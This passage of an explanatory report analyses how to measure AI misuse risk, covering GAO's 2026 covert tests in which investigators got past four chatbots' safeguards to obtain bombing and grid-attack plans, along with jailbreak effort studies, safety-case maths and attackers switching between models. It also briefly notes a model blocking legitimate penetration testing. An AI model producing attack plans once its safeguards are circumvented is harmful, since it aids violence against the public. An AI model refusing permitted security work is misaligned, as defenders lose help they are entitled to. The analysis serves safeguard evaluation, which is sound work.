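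In the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, the ECB in effect set threat and vulnerability to 1 and examined consequence, so nobody needed to estimate the chance of an attack or decide whether criminals or a foreign government would carry it out. Much of what the banks learned would also help after an accident, such as a faulty software update that corrupted the same databases.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, recommends a similar approach for other industries. Its *Handbook for Cyber Stress Tests* (2025) includes a sample questionnaire in which a hospital describes its defences at each stage of an attack and then has to assume that they failed. The first questions ask how the hospital would stop a malicious email and what would happen if those measures didn't work. Later questions suppose that the attackers spread to other computers and try to reach medical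 devices.

The ECB's results, announced on July 26, 2024, showed that banks had response and recovery plans but had room for improvement. The ECB wanted them to prepare for a wide enough range of cyberattacks, meet their own recovery targets, and properly assess their dependence on outside IT companies and the losses an attack could cause. The results did not change its guidance on how much capital each bank should hold. The ECB published few details of the weaknesses to avoid helping hackers, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024).

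The Bank of England also ran a cyber stress test in 2024. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that customers may be unable to switch to another provider when an attack disrupts wholesale payments, the large payments between financial institutions. A red team that took control of a payment system might not discover this, because it would have to stop before interrupting the service.

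Testers who assume that prevention has failed still have to choose what the attack damages. A bank that can restore its databases in a day may have no good response to the theft of its customers' records, because restoring a backup doesn't undo a theft. An attacker who knows that a bank relies on its backups may also try to damage those first. The ECB described its scenario as "severe but plausible", so it still used plausibility as a filter.

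A bank also needs a rough probability of a successful attack when it decides how much to spend. Suppose better backups would cost €2 million a year and reduce the loss from an attack on the core databases from €100 million to €60 million. They are worth buying if the chance of such an attack succeeding is above 5% a year. The ECB's test can help the bank estimate the two losses, and a red team can show whether an attacker could reach the databases, but neither can establish whether the chance is 1% or 10%.

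## The US government's 2026 covert tests of four AI platforms

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four AI platforms as an adversary would. Its investigators began with two kinds of attack and tried to get feasible plans for them from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each platform produced a plan even though its safeguards responded.

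Senator Maggie Hassan asked for the study. GAO dated its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), October 16 and released it to the public on November 18.

### How GAO designed the tests

After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, both defined by the harm they would do: a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid that would damage the economy. It then used usage statistics to identify the four most popular generative AI platforms as of April 2026, which were Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

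Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, which kept them from giving the bombing to whichever platforms they expected to be weakest. They also reported each platform's results under a random letter from A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product planned which attack. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators tested each platform once and that GAO redacted the details to prevent misuse.

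All four platforms produced a plan, so the letters don't hide which ones did. They do hide which platform gave the most complete plan and which reacted most strongly to the requests. This keeps would-be attackers from learning which product to try, but also leaves a school or company unable to tell which is safest to buy.

The investigators could not carry out the attacks to see whether the plans worked. They asked experts which parts they could safely check, then relied on research, surveillance of the sites and interviews. They consulted, among others, the commander of a big-city bomb squad.

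These checks found mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one platform had put roads in the wrong place and that high walls at another site would have blocked the view. GAO still judged that each platform had given enough information to plan and carry out an attack. This judgement concerns feasibility, so it is weaker evidence than a bank's red team provides when it gets into the payment system.

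### Four refusals and four plans

GAO's main results were:

| Question | Platforms for which the answer was yes |
|---|---|
| Did the platform deny requests, remove information or suspend the account? | 4 of 4 |
| Did the investigators circumvent the safeguards? | 4 of 4 |
| Did the platform provide information that someone could use in an attack? | 4 of 4 |
| Did the platform suggest when to attack? | 3 of 4 |
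| Could GAO verify that the information was sufficient? | 4 of 4 |

Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, among other things.

The first row alone makes the safeguards look effective. Developers often test a model by sending it a long list of harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. By that measure, a platform that refused the investigators many times before giving in would score well. If a shop's staff turn a teenager away 40 times and sell them vodka on the 41st visit, the teenager still gets the vodka, even though the staff refused 98% of the requests.

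A low failure rate on single requests can also add up to a high one for a persistent user. Suppose a platform refuses 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 100 requests then has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Real attempts are not independent. A user may learn something from each refusal, which would raise the chance, or every version of the request may run into the same filter, which would lower it. Either way, the 99% refusal rate does not show how likely a persistent user is to succeed.

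Refusals still have some value, because someone who asks a chatbot about bombs out of idle curiosity may stop after the first refusal. GAO's investigators were doing a job and had no reason to stop, so their tests provide little evidence of how many casual users the safeguards deter.

Suspending an account can stop a persistent user only if it happens early enough. If the platform in the example locked the account after ten refusals, the chance of a harmful answer would fall from 63% to just under 10% for a user who didn't open another account. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one platform in GAO's tests locked the account only after providing the information. Another platform erased parts of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake.

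A late suspension could still help if the company also alerted the police, who might have time to act before an attack. OpenAI has said it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). A count of refusals would leave out this protection too.

The safeguards "failed to prevent" the plans, as Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, but they may have slowed the investigators down, a possibility some press coverage overlooked. The 12-hour limit covers both the time spent getting past the safeguards and the time spent on the plan, so nobody can tell from it whether the safeguards added ten minutes or ten hours. Finding out would require a measure of attacker effort, such as the extra time a tester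 needs when the safeguards are switched on.

### Four tests

GAO found that each of the four platforms gave a determined tester a feasible plan for one kind of attack. It did not test whether the platforms asked about the bombing would also have helped with the grid attack, or vice versa.

Four tests are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed. If the investigators had an 80% chance of success with each platform, they would succeed with all four about 41% of the time. With a 50% chance, they would do so about 6% of the time, and with a 10% chance, once in 10,000 tries. So the results are good evidence against the idea that the safeguards nearly always stop testers like these, but they don't show whether the safeguards fail every time or two times in three. The calculation also assumes that the four tests were independent, which they probably weren't, since the same office ran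 them all.

The results don't support a comparison between the two scenarios either. Both had perfect scores, but each involved only two platforms, so a real difference in difficulty could easily have gone unnoticed.

The report says that AI is "empowering" less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge. That may be true, but the tests included no unskilled people. Investigators who have talked to experts about explosives and the grid can probably recognise a useful answer, while a novice might accept a useless one. Bot Mutiny noted that GAO's summary does not say how often ordinary users could get the same results.

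### How much did AI add?

The most serious criticism of the study came from the companies, which objected that GAO had no control group of testers who looked for the same material with a search engine and no AI. GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new" but said the platforms added speed by combining it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

A comparison could have tested that. Suppose researchers ask 40 people to produce a plan in 12 hours and let only half of them use AI. If 16 of the 20 people with AI succeed and only 2 of the 20 without it do, AI makes a large difference. If 15 of those without it succeed, AI makes hardly any difference. GAO ran something like the AI half of this experiment, with four tests instead of 20 people, so its results are compatible with both outcomes.

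GAO's claim is still plausible. Turning facts scattered over dozens of websites into a plan means finding, checking and combining them, which takes time and some knowledge. Language models are good at this work. But "weeks or months" is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, and the four tests did not measure that.

The time saved also matters more for some attackers than for others. A patient group with trained members could spend a month on research and lose little. An angry person acting alone might lose interest after a week, but might attack if planning took only an evening. A model of attackers' choices would have to include an estimate of how many such people there are, which the tests don't provide.

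The safeguards still failed in these tests. The companies built them to stop their products from helping with attacks, and the products helped anyway. Whether a person could have found the same facts elsewhere affects only how much harm the failure does.

### How many people would try?

The tests provide evidence about only part of the vulnerability term in the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Someone with a feasible plan still needs money, materials and nerve, and may be caught while preparing.

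GAO's results would be the same whether 2 or 200 people a year got such a plan from a chatbot and meant to use it. If one in 20 of them succeeded, 2 people a year would mean one attack every ten years on average, and 200 would mean ten attacks a year.

There is some evidence that people with violent aims turn to AI. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. These cases do not establish how many such people there are, or whether they would have acted without AI. The shootings are also a different kind of attack from the two that GAO tested.

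Hassan told reporters that if Congress does not act, "it is a question of when, not if" somebody uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. She may be right, but showing that would require evidence about attackers' intentions, and GAO was not studying attackers.

### The companies' replies and what Congress may do

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, and Google pointed out that the investigators had tested earlier models. The results may therefore not describe the products on sale in November, but only a new test could show whether the same testers would now fail.

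Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify the results. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged that work remained.

SpaceXAI noted that GAO had used a paid US account, which it said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. A free account might therefore have met stricter safeguards, but an attacker can pay for a subscription too. The better argument for treating paying customers as less risky is that a payment can help the police identify them. That might deter some attackers, though it would matter less to someone who expected to die in the attack.

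GAO's report ends with concluding observations and has no recommendations section. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who presented it, said the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk.

Any new requirements would have to come from Congress. Hassan is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks. She wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards, make companies report illegal activity to the police, and set up a process for keeping protections up to date.

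"Adequate" will be hard to define. If it meant that no tester could ever get a harmful plan, the versions GAO tested would all have failed, and perhaps every other capable model would too. All four might have passed if it meant only that a model refuses most harmful requests. A useful rule would have to specify how skilled a tester the safeguards must withstand, and for how long.

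## Measuring AI safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them

Developers often report how well their safeguards work as a refusal rate. OpenAI, for example, reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5% of the jailbreaks in a set of cyberattack tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks are inputs designed to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.

The alternative is to measure attacker effort by giving capable testers a goal, letting them change their approach whenever it fails, and recording the time, skill and money they need to succeed. This can lead to a very different assessment of the same model.

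### What a refusal rate counts

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot with 1,000 attempts to get harmful help. Of these, 900 use a familiar approach, and the chatbot refuses all of them. The other 100 use an unusual approach, and the chatbot refuses only 20. The overall refusal rate is 92%, but an attacker who knows the unusual approach will succeed 80% of the time.

The developer decides how often each approach appears in the test, and could raise the refusal rate to 99.2% without changing the chatbot by adding 9,000 more attempts of the familiar kind. Attackers look for the easiest approach that works, however rare it is in the test. The average refusal rate would be a good guide if they instead picked approaches at random, in the same proportions as the test set.

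Refusal rates are still useful. A developer can easily repeat the same test after every update, and a drop from 92% to 70% would be a clear warning.

### How repeated tries add up

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For different values of p and k, this gives:

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
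|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 6.7% | 6.7% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

By the same formula, an attacker would need two tries for a better than even chance of success against a model that refuses 59% of the time, and eight against one that refuses 91.5% of the time. The failure rate falls by almost four-fifths, but the attacker needs only six more tries.

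The bottom row of the table comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes developers' own tests of "prompt injection" attacks, defined there as inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards. The success rate had been falling slightly, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have a 6.7% chance of success, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. A developer who counted only single tries could report a 93% refusal rate for the same model.

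Real tries are not independent, however. Suppose half of all attacks always work on a certain model and the other half never do. Attackers who each repeat a single attack would again succeed 50% of the time within ten tries, but they would do equally well with one try or a thousand. The ten-try success rate is the same for this model as for one on which every try has an independent 6.7% chance of working.

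A refusal rate also doesn't measure how much attackers learn from each refusal. Timing how long a skilled tester takes to defeat the safeguards accounts for this, because the tester learns from refusals along the way.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has been measuring how long its own experts take to defeat AI safeguards. In its early tests, they needed hardly any time. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that four models gave harmful responses in 90–100% of cases when researchers repeated basic attacks five times.

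The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that some safeguards had become much stronger. The institute's experts looked for a "universal" jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. For requests about biological weapons, they needed 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later, about 40 times as long. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

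Part of that difference depends on what others had already published. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the experts had to develop a new attack for the second model. If somebody published that attack, the next person might also need only a few minutes.

In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the company's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described as having its strongest safeguards. According to The Decoder, the testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours. This doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour test, which concerned biology rather than hacking.

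Protection varies widely between subjects and between companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to defeat and others about five hours. He also warned that a model can look robust in its developer's published tests because the company has concentrated on a few kinds of misuse, then fail on others within days of release.

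More capable models are not reliably harder to defeat. Using data from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributed the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort companies put into them.

However, hours of expert work can understate how hard safeguards are for an ordinary attacker to defeat. What takes an expert seven hours might take a novice weeks, or the novice might never succeed. The experts may also have had help that an outsider lacks. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI let it see the reasoning of the company's internal monitoring models and switched off some protections so that the testers could examine the others separately.

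Effort can also be measured in money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The result for the last two models gives only a lower limit on the cost, since testers with a larger budget might have succeeded.

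Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 are hard to interpret for a similar reason. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. This is encouraging, but 1,000 hours spread over many people is a different test from 1,000 hours by one determined expert. If 500 people had spent two hours each, none of them would have worked for as long as the institute's testers did on GPT-5.5.

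People can also disagree about what counts as defeating a safeguard. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined answers a researcher had presented as failures of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that some came from a different model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A test that counts any answer as a success will underestimate the effort needed to get dangerous help.

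### From hours to expected harm

Suppose a company learns that its safeguards take 30 hours to defeat. Whether that is enough depends on how many people would persist that long and what they could do afterwards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The paper's developer is hypothetical, and the threat it considers is an amateur with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who tries to cause large-scale harm.

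The calculation has six steps:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what the amateur would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get useful answers from the protected model. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled as the hours pass.
3. Testers who would have lost their accounts carry on, but the developer adds time to their totals. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account. If a tester works for 6 hours and would have been banned four times, and replacing an account takes 5 hours, the total effort is 26 hours.
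4. The developer combines the testers' results into an estimate of the time needed to get each number of answers.
5. Experts estimate how many amateurs would make an attempt each year, how long they would persist and how much harm a success would do. They also estimate the chance of success after a given amount of time, both with no AI assistant and with an unprotected one.
6. The developer adds the time spent on defeating safeguards to the estimate for the unprotected assistant, calculates the expected harm, and subtracts the harm that would have happened without any assistant.

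In symbols, the expected harm in each case is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average harm from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after t hours, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The risk the assistant adds is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the second of these uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

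Suppose 20 amateurs a year make an attempt, and a success would injure 100 people on average. Half of them give up after 100 hours and half after 400. The safeguards add three hours of delay to every hour of useful work, so someone who spends 400 hours gets only as far as they would in 100 hours without safeguards.

| | Chance of success after 100 hours | Chance of success after 400 hours | Expected injuries a year |
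|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | 50 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | 30% | 400 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 10% | 120 |

The assistant adds 350 injuries a year without safeguards and 70 with them, so the safeguards prevent 80% of the added harm. That percentage would be the same if there were 200 attempts a year instead of 20. It would also change fairly little if everyone gave up after 100 hours (89%) or 400 (77%). So in this example, the developer can judge how much the safeguards help without knowing how many people want to cause harm. But to decide whether 70 injuries a year is realistic or acceptable, the developer would have to estimate the number of attempts, which is as hard here as it was for the 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

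The method still improves on estimating the probability of each attack directly, because the testers look for the easiest attack themselves and nobody has to guess which one attackers will choose. It only works if the testers try hard, since a half-hearted tester makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues would therefore pay testers for succeeding, drop those who do much worse than the rest, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company.

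The paper lists six assumptions behind its model and says that some are false but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious figures. One assumption is that the assistant's abilities don't affect the number of attempts. But more people may attempt an attack if an assistant makes it look feasible. If the protected assistant doubled the number of attempts in the example to 40, it would add 190 injuries a year instead of 70.

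The model also assumes that attempts are independent, which is false if one person's success helps the next. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. This seems right for comparing safeguards, but a company that used the model to announce a precise level of risk would be claiming far more than it knew.

### When somebody shares a working method

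Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a chatbot, but only 50 would spend at least 10 hours trying, and only 10 of those would spend at least 100. If the safeguards take 10 hours to defeat, 50 people can get through. Raising the effort to 100 hours stops 40 of them.

This benefit can disappear if one of the remaining 10 posts a working method online. Suppose anyone can follow the instructions in half an hour, and 400 of the 1,000 people are willing to spend that long. Then 400 people get through a safeguard that was supposed to take 100 hours to defeat.

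Stronger safeguards still help, because fewer people find a method they could share. Raising the effort from 10 hours to 100 cuts the number of finders from 50 to 10. If each finder has a 5% chance of posting the method, the chance that at least one does falls from 92% to 40%. The expected number of people who get through falls from about 373 to 167, a reduction of about 55%, compared with 80% for the number of finders.

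The person who finds a jailbreak may not want to misuse the chatbot. Clymer and colleagues point out that many other people look for jailbreaks after a model's release and may share what they find. If hundreds of hobbyists are searching for fun, the chance that a jailbreak is published depends more on them than on the 10 determined misusers. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example pays people who report jailbreaks, and also buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what an amateur might pay.

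Fast repairs limit the damage. If the company in the example fixes the weakness within a day of its publication, when only 20 other people have used it, the expected number who get through falls from 167 to about 18. A company can do this only while it runs the model on its own computers, because it cannot repair copies of an "open-weight" model that people have already downloaded.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards caused by a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, so a developer who promised to respond within one month would have acted in time. The risk rose this slowly because they assumed that an amateur needs weeks or months of help to do serious harm. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a user could cause the harm within days. GAO's investigators got their attack plans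 in under 12 hours, so a repair the following week would have come too late to keep the plans from them.

Circumventing safeguards may also be getting easier relative to building and maintaining them, according to some evidence cited by Bengio and colleagues. In one study, as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to produce unwanted behaviour. However, that evidence concerns tampering with a model's training, not persuading a finished chatbot to answer. The UK institute's experts found that persuading a chatbot was taking more effort, at least for biological requests to the best-protected models.

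The institute also expects dangerous abilities to become cheaper to develop, because the cost of building a model at any given skill level keeps falling. It therefore sees strong safeguards on leading models as a way to gain time for other defences.

### Monitoring and the cost to legitimate users

Monitoring and bans can raise the effort needed to defeat safeguards without any change to the model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from an AI policy research organisation, lists monitoring and access control as the two kinds of safeguard that developers apply when a model is used. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company first suspends an account that makes repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally bans the account. It also checks customers' identities to make opening another account slow and risky, and reports the worst cases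 to the police.

These measures also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 1,000 want to misuse it, and a filter flags 95% of them and 1% of everyone else. The filter will flag 950 misusers and 9,990 innocent people. If the company bans everyone it flags, more than 90% of the banned users will be innocent.

Waiting for several flags would spare most people whose requests looked suspicious by accident, but not those whose jobs involve suspicious requests, like the red teams that banks hire to break into their systems. Anthropic acknowledged that security professionals do this work routinely and that it differs from an attack mainly in who does it and with what permission. It still expected Fable 5 to block penetration testing and similar activities until the company had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

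When Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks. Everyone who triggers the filter gets weaker help, including both attackers and defenders such as a hospital's security team.

Companies can reduce this drawback by treating users differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Mythos 5.1 as two forms of the same model with different levels of safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Both approaches depend more on identifying people correctly, and they make a trusted customer's account more valuable to a thief.

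Repairs after a test can be hard to check too. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the UK institute defeated them, but The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Similarly, the rules for banks' red-team tests do not require the testers to try again after the repairs. In both cases, the figure for attacker effort was measured against the old defences.

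In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced ones) until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. He wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

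Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of building AI depends partly on what safeguards developers use and how they test them, and is not a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. The pause follows from that view and resembles the first rule in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, under which a developer does not release a model until its estimated risk is below a set limit.

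Amodei's statement about the pause gives no figure for the required standard, so outsiders can't tell how close the filters are to meeting it. A target based on attacker effort would be easier to check. For example, a company could promise not to release a model until ten skilled teams, each working for 200 hours, had failed to find a universal jailbreak. It could also limit how many legitimate requests the filters may block, because a filter that blocked everything would pass the first test.

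## AI misuse when users can choose among models

A company can make its model harder to misuse, but people who want harmful help can use another company's model, or download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The harm that one model adds therefore depends partly on what else is available.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) is one of the first systematic attempts to estimate harm from AI misuse. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, the method DHS had used for bioterrorism, to nine kinds of cyberattack.

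### From nine scenarios to an annual loss

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Five levels of attacker, four groups of targets and ten methods would give 200 combinations, so Murray and colleagues needed a way to choose. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed any they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also left out attacks that AI would barely help with and near-duplicates of others on the list. The remaining nine scenarios range from an amateur altering an invoice to a government stealing secrets.

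For each scenario, the expected loss in a year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers estimated each attack's chance of success by breaking it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things hackers try to do, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. They assumed an attack succeeds only if every step in the scenario succeeds.

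Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 20 invoice frauds a year. Each fraud requires three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, so 10% of attempts succeed. If each success costs the victim $50,000, the annual loss is $10 million. If AI then raises the success rate of the first step to 75% and lets each gang make 30 attempts a year, 15% of attempts succeed and the annual loss rises to $22.5 million.

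The figures without AI came mostly from news reports, police and government agencies, and security companies. To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test problems, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They asked experts how each number in the formula would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular problem. In autumn 2025, leading models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The experts also considered a future AI that could solve every problem in both sets.

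The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, each expert made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts for the other eight. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible figures.

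A computer combined the estimates by picking an expert at random, drawing a value from that expert's range for each quantity, and multiplying the values together. Repeating this many times gave a spread of possible annual losses.

### What the estimates showed

AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. A model that could solve every test problem would raise losses considerably further. The increases did not come from any single number in the formula, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

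The expected loss fell for government espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original figures had, which lowered some averages, so the falls may not be real.

The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Eight of the nine results rely entirely on the simulated experts, so they may be too low.

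Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They thought the results could still help people decide which risks to tackle first. But comparisons between risks are the results that attackers are most likely to distort by switching.

### When attackers switch scenarios

In the researchers' estimates, the number of attackers in a scenario can rise as AI improves. They included small and large targets to see whether AI would help attackers move to larger ones, and found some sign of this for attacks on infrastructure but no clear sign for ransomware. They estimated each scenario separately, though, so a gang that gives up one kind of attack doesn't appear in another. The paper acknowledges that criminals adapt, giving the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them and now increasingly just steals them.

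Suppose that, besides the 100 gangs committing invoice fraud with AI, another 20 break into companies with stolen passwords. Each password gang makes 10 attempts a year, 10% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. Banks then start phoning customers to check changed invoices, which halves the success rate of invoice fraud. An invoice gang now does $112,500 of damage a year, while a password gang does $200,000. If the gangs' profits are proportional to the damage they do, many invoice gangs have a reason to switch to stolen passwords.

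| Annual loss | Before the phone checks | Forecast without switching | If half the invoice gangs switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | $22.5m | $11.3m | $5.6m |
| Stolen passwords | $4m | $4m | $14m |
| Total | $26.5m | $15.3m | $19.6m |

The phone checks are still worthwhile, but they save $6.9 million instead of $11.3 million. The forecast also ranks invoice fraud first even though stolen passwords have become the bigger problem.

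Some of the estimates still hold. The phone checks halve the success rate of invoice fraud, and a break-in costs $200,000. Both figures describe what happens once somebody attempts an attack, though the success rate could change if the newcomers are less skilled. The list of steps in each attack is also still right, so a defender can see where an extra check would help. The number of attackers, the total for each scenario and the ranking of the scenarios no longer hold, because they all depend on what attackers choose to do.

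### When attackers switch models

The study also assumes that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities, either by defeating the safeguards of a closed model or by modifying an open-weight one. Murray and colleagues suggested that later versions could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets this access. They left that probability out because even leading models could still be jailbroken.

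Tests of one model can't establish the probability that an attacker will get past the safeguards on at least one of several models. If an attacker has a 30% chance of defeating the safeguards on each of three equally useful models, and the chances are independent, the chance of defeating at least one is 66%. If one of the three is an open-weight model without working safeguards, the chance is 100%.

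The same problem affects measures of attacker effort. Suppose a criminal wants to build a hacking tool. With the best model, the work would take 7 hours of ordinary programming, which the model will do, and 3 hours of work that it refuses. Defeating its safeguards would take 30 hours. A weaker open-weight model refuses nothing, but with it the ordinary programming would take 13 hours and the remaining work 5.

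| Approach | Hours needed |
|---|---|
| Best model only | 30 + 7 + 3 = 40 |
| Open-weight model only | 13 + 5 = 18 |
| Best model for the ordinary part, open-weight model for the rest | 7 + 5 = 12 |

Without safeguards, the best model would do the whole job in 10 hours. Safeguards that take 30 hours to defeat therefore delay this criminal by only 2 hours. If the developer made them take 60 hours to defeat, the criminal would still need only 12 hours for the job.

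But if the open-weight model couldn't do the second part at all, the criminal would need 40 hours, and every extra hour of protection would count. Safeguards on the best model matter most for tasks that only that model can do. They also delay misuse until freely available models catch up.

### How models compare on 1,849 harmful prompts

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports how much models differ in what they will answer. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, gave 1,849 human-written prompts to six models in September 2026. The prompts covered eight kinds of hacking and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another AI model judged the answers and counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

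| Model | Share of prompts that led to a violation |
|---|---|
| Leading open-weight model | 44% |
| Every closed frontier model | under 16% |
| The two best closed models | under 1% |

The open-weight model gave about 810 harmful answers, while the two best models each gave fewer than 20. Oathout and colleagues concluded that when a frontier model refuses an ordinary question about a common security tool, the developer who asked loses help and an attacker will use a more permissive model.

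This is convincing for basic questions, which almost any model can answer. It is less convincing for difficult attacks, because the test did not measure whether the open-weight model's answers were as good as a frontier model's could have been. Each prompt was also a single request, so the figures don't show what a persistent user could get. The 44% may understate what users can get from the open-weight model, because they can modify it to refuse less. Scale also sells this kind of testing, including to frontier labs, so it has an interest in showing that models need it.

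Copying a closed model can also produce a capable model that lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese companies secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It attributes more than 151 million of these exchanges, from between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. Anthropic found in its own research that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities even if few of the answers are about dangerous subjects, and says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with these companies, but its finding about copied models doesn't depend on who did the copying.

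### What misusers did in 2026

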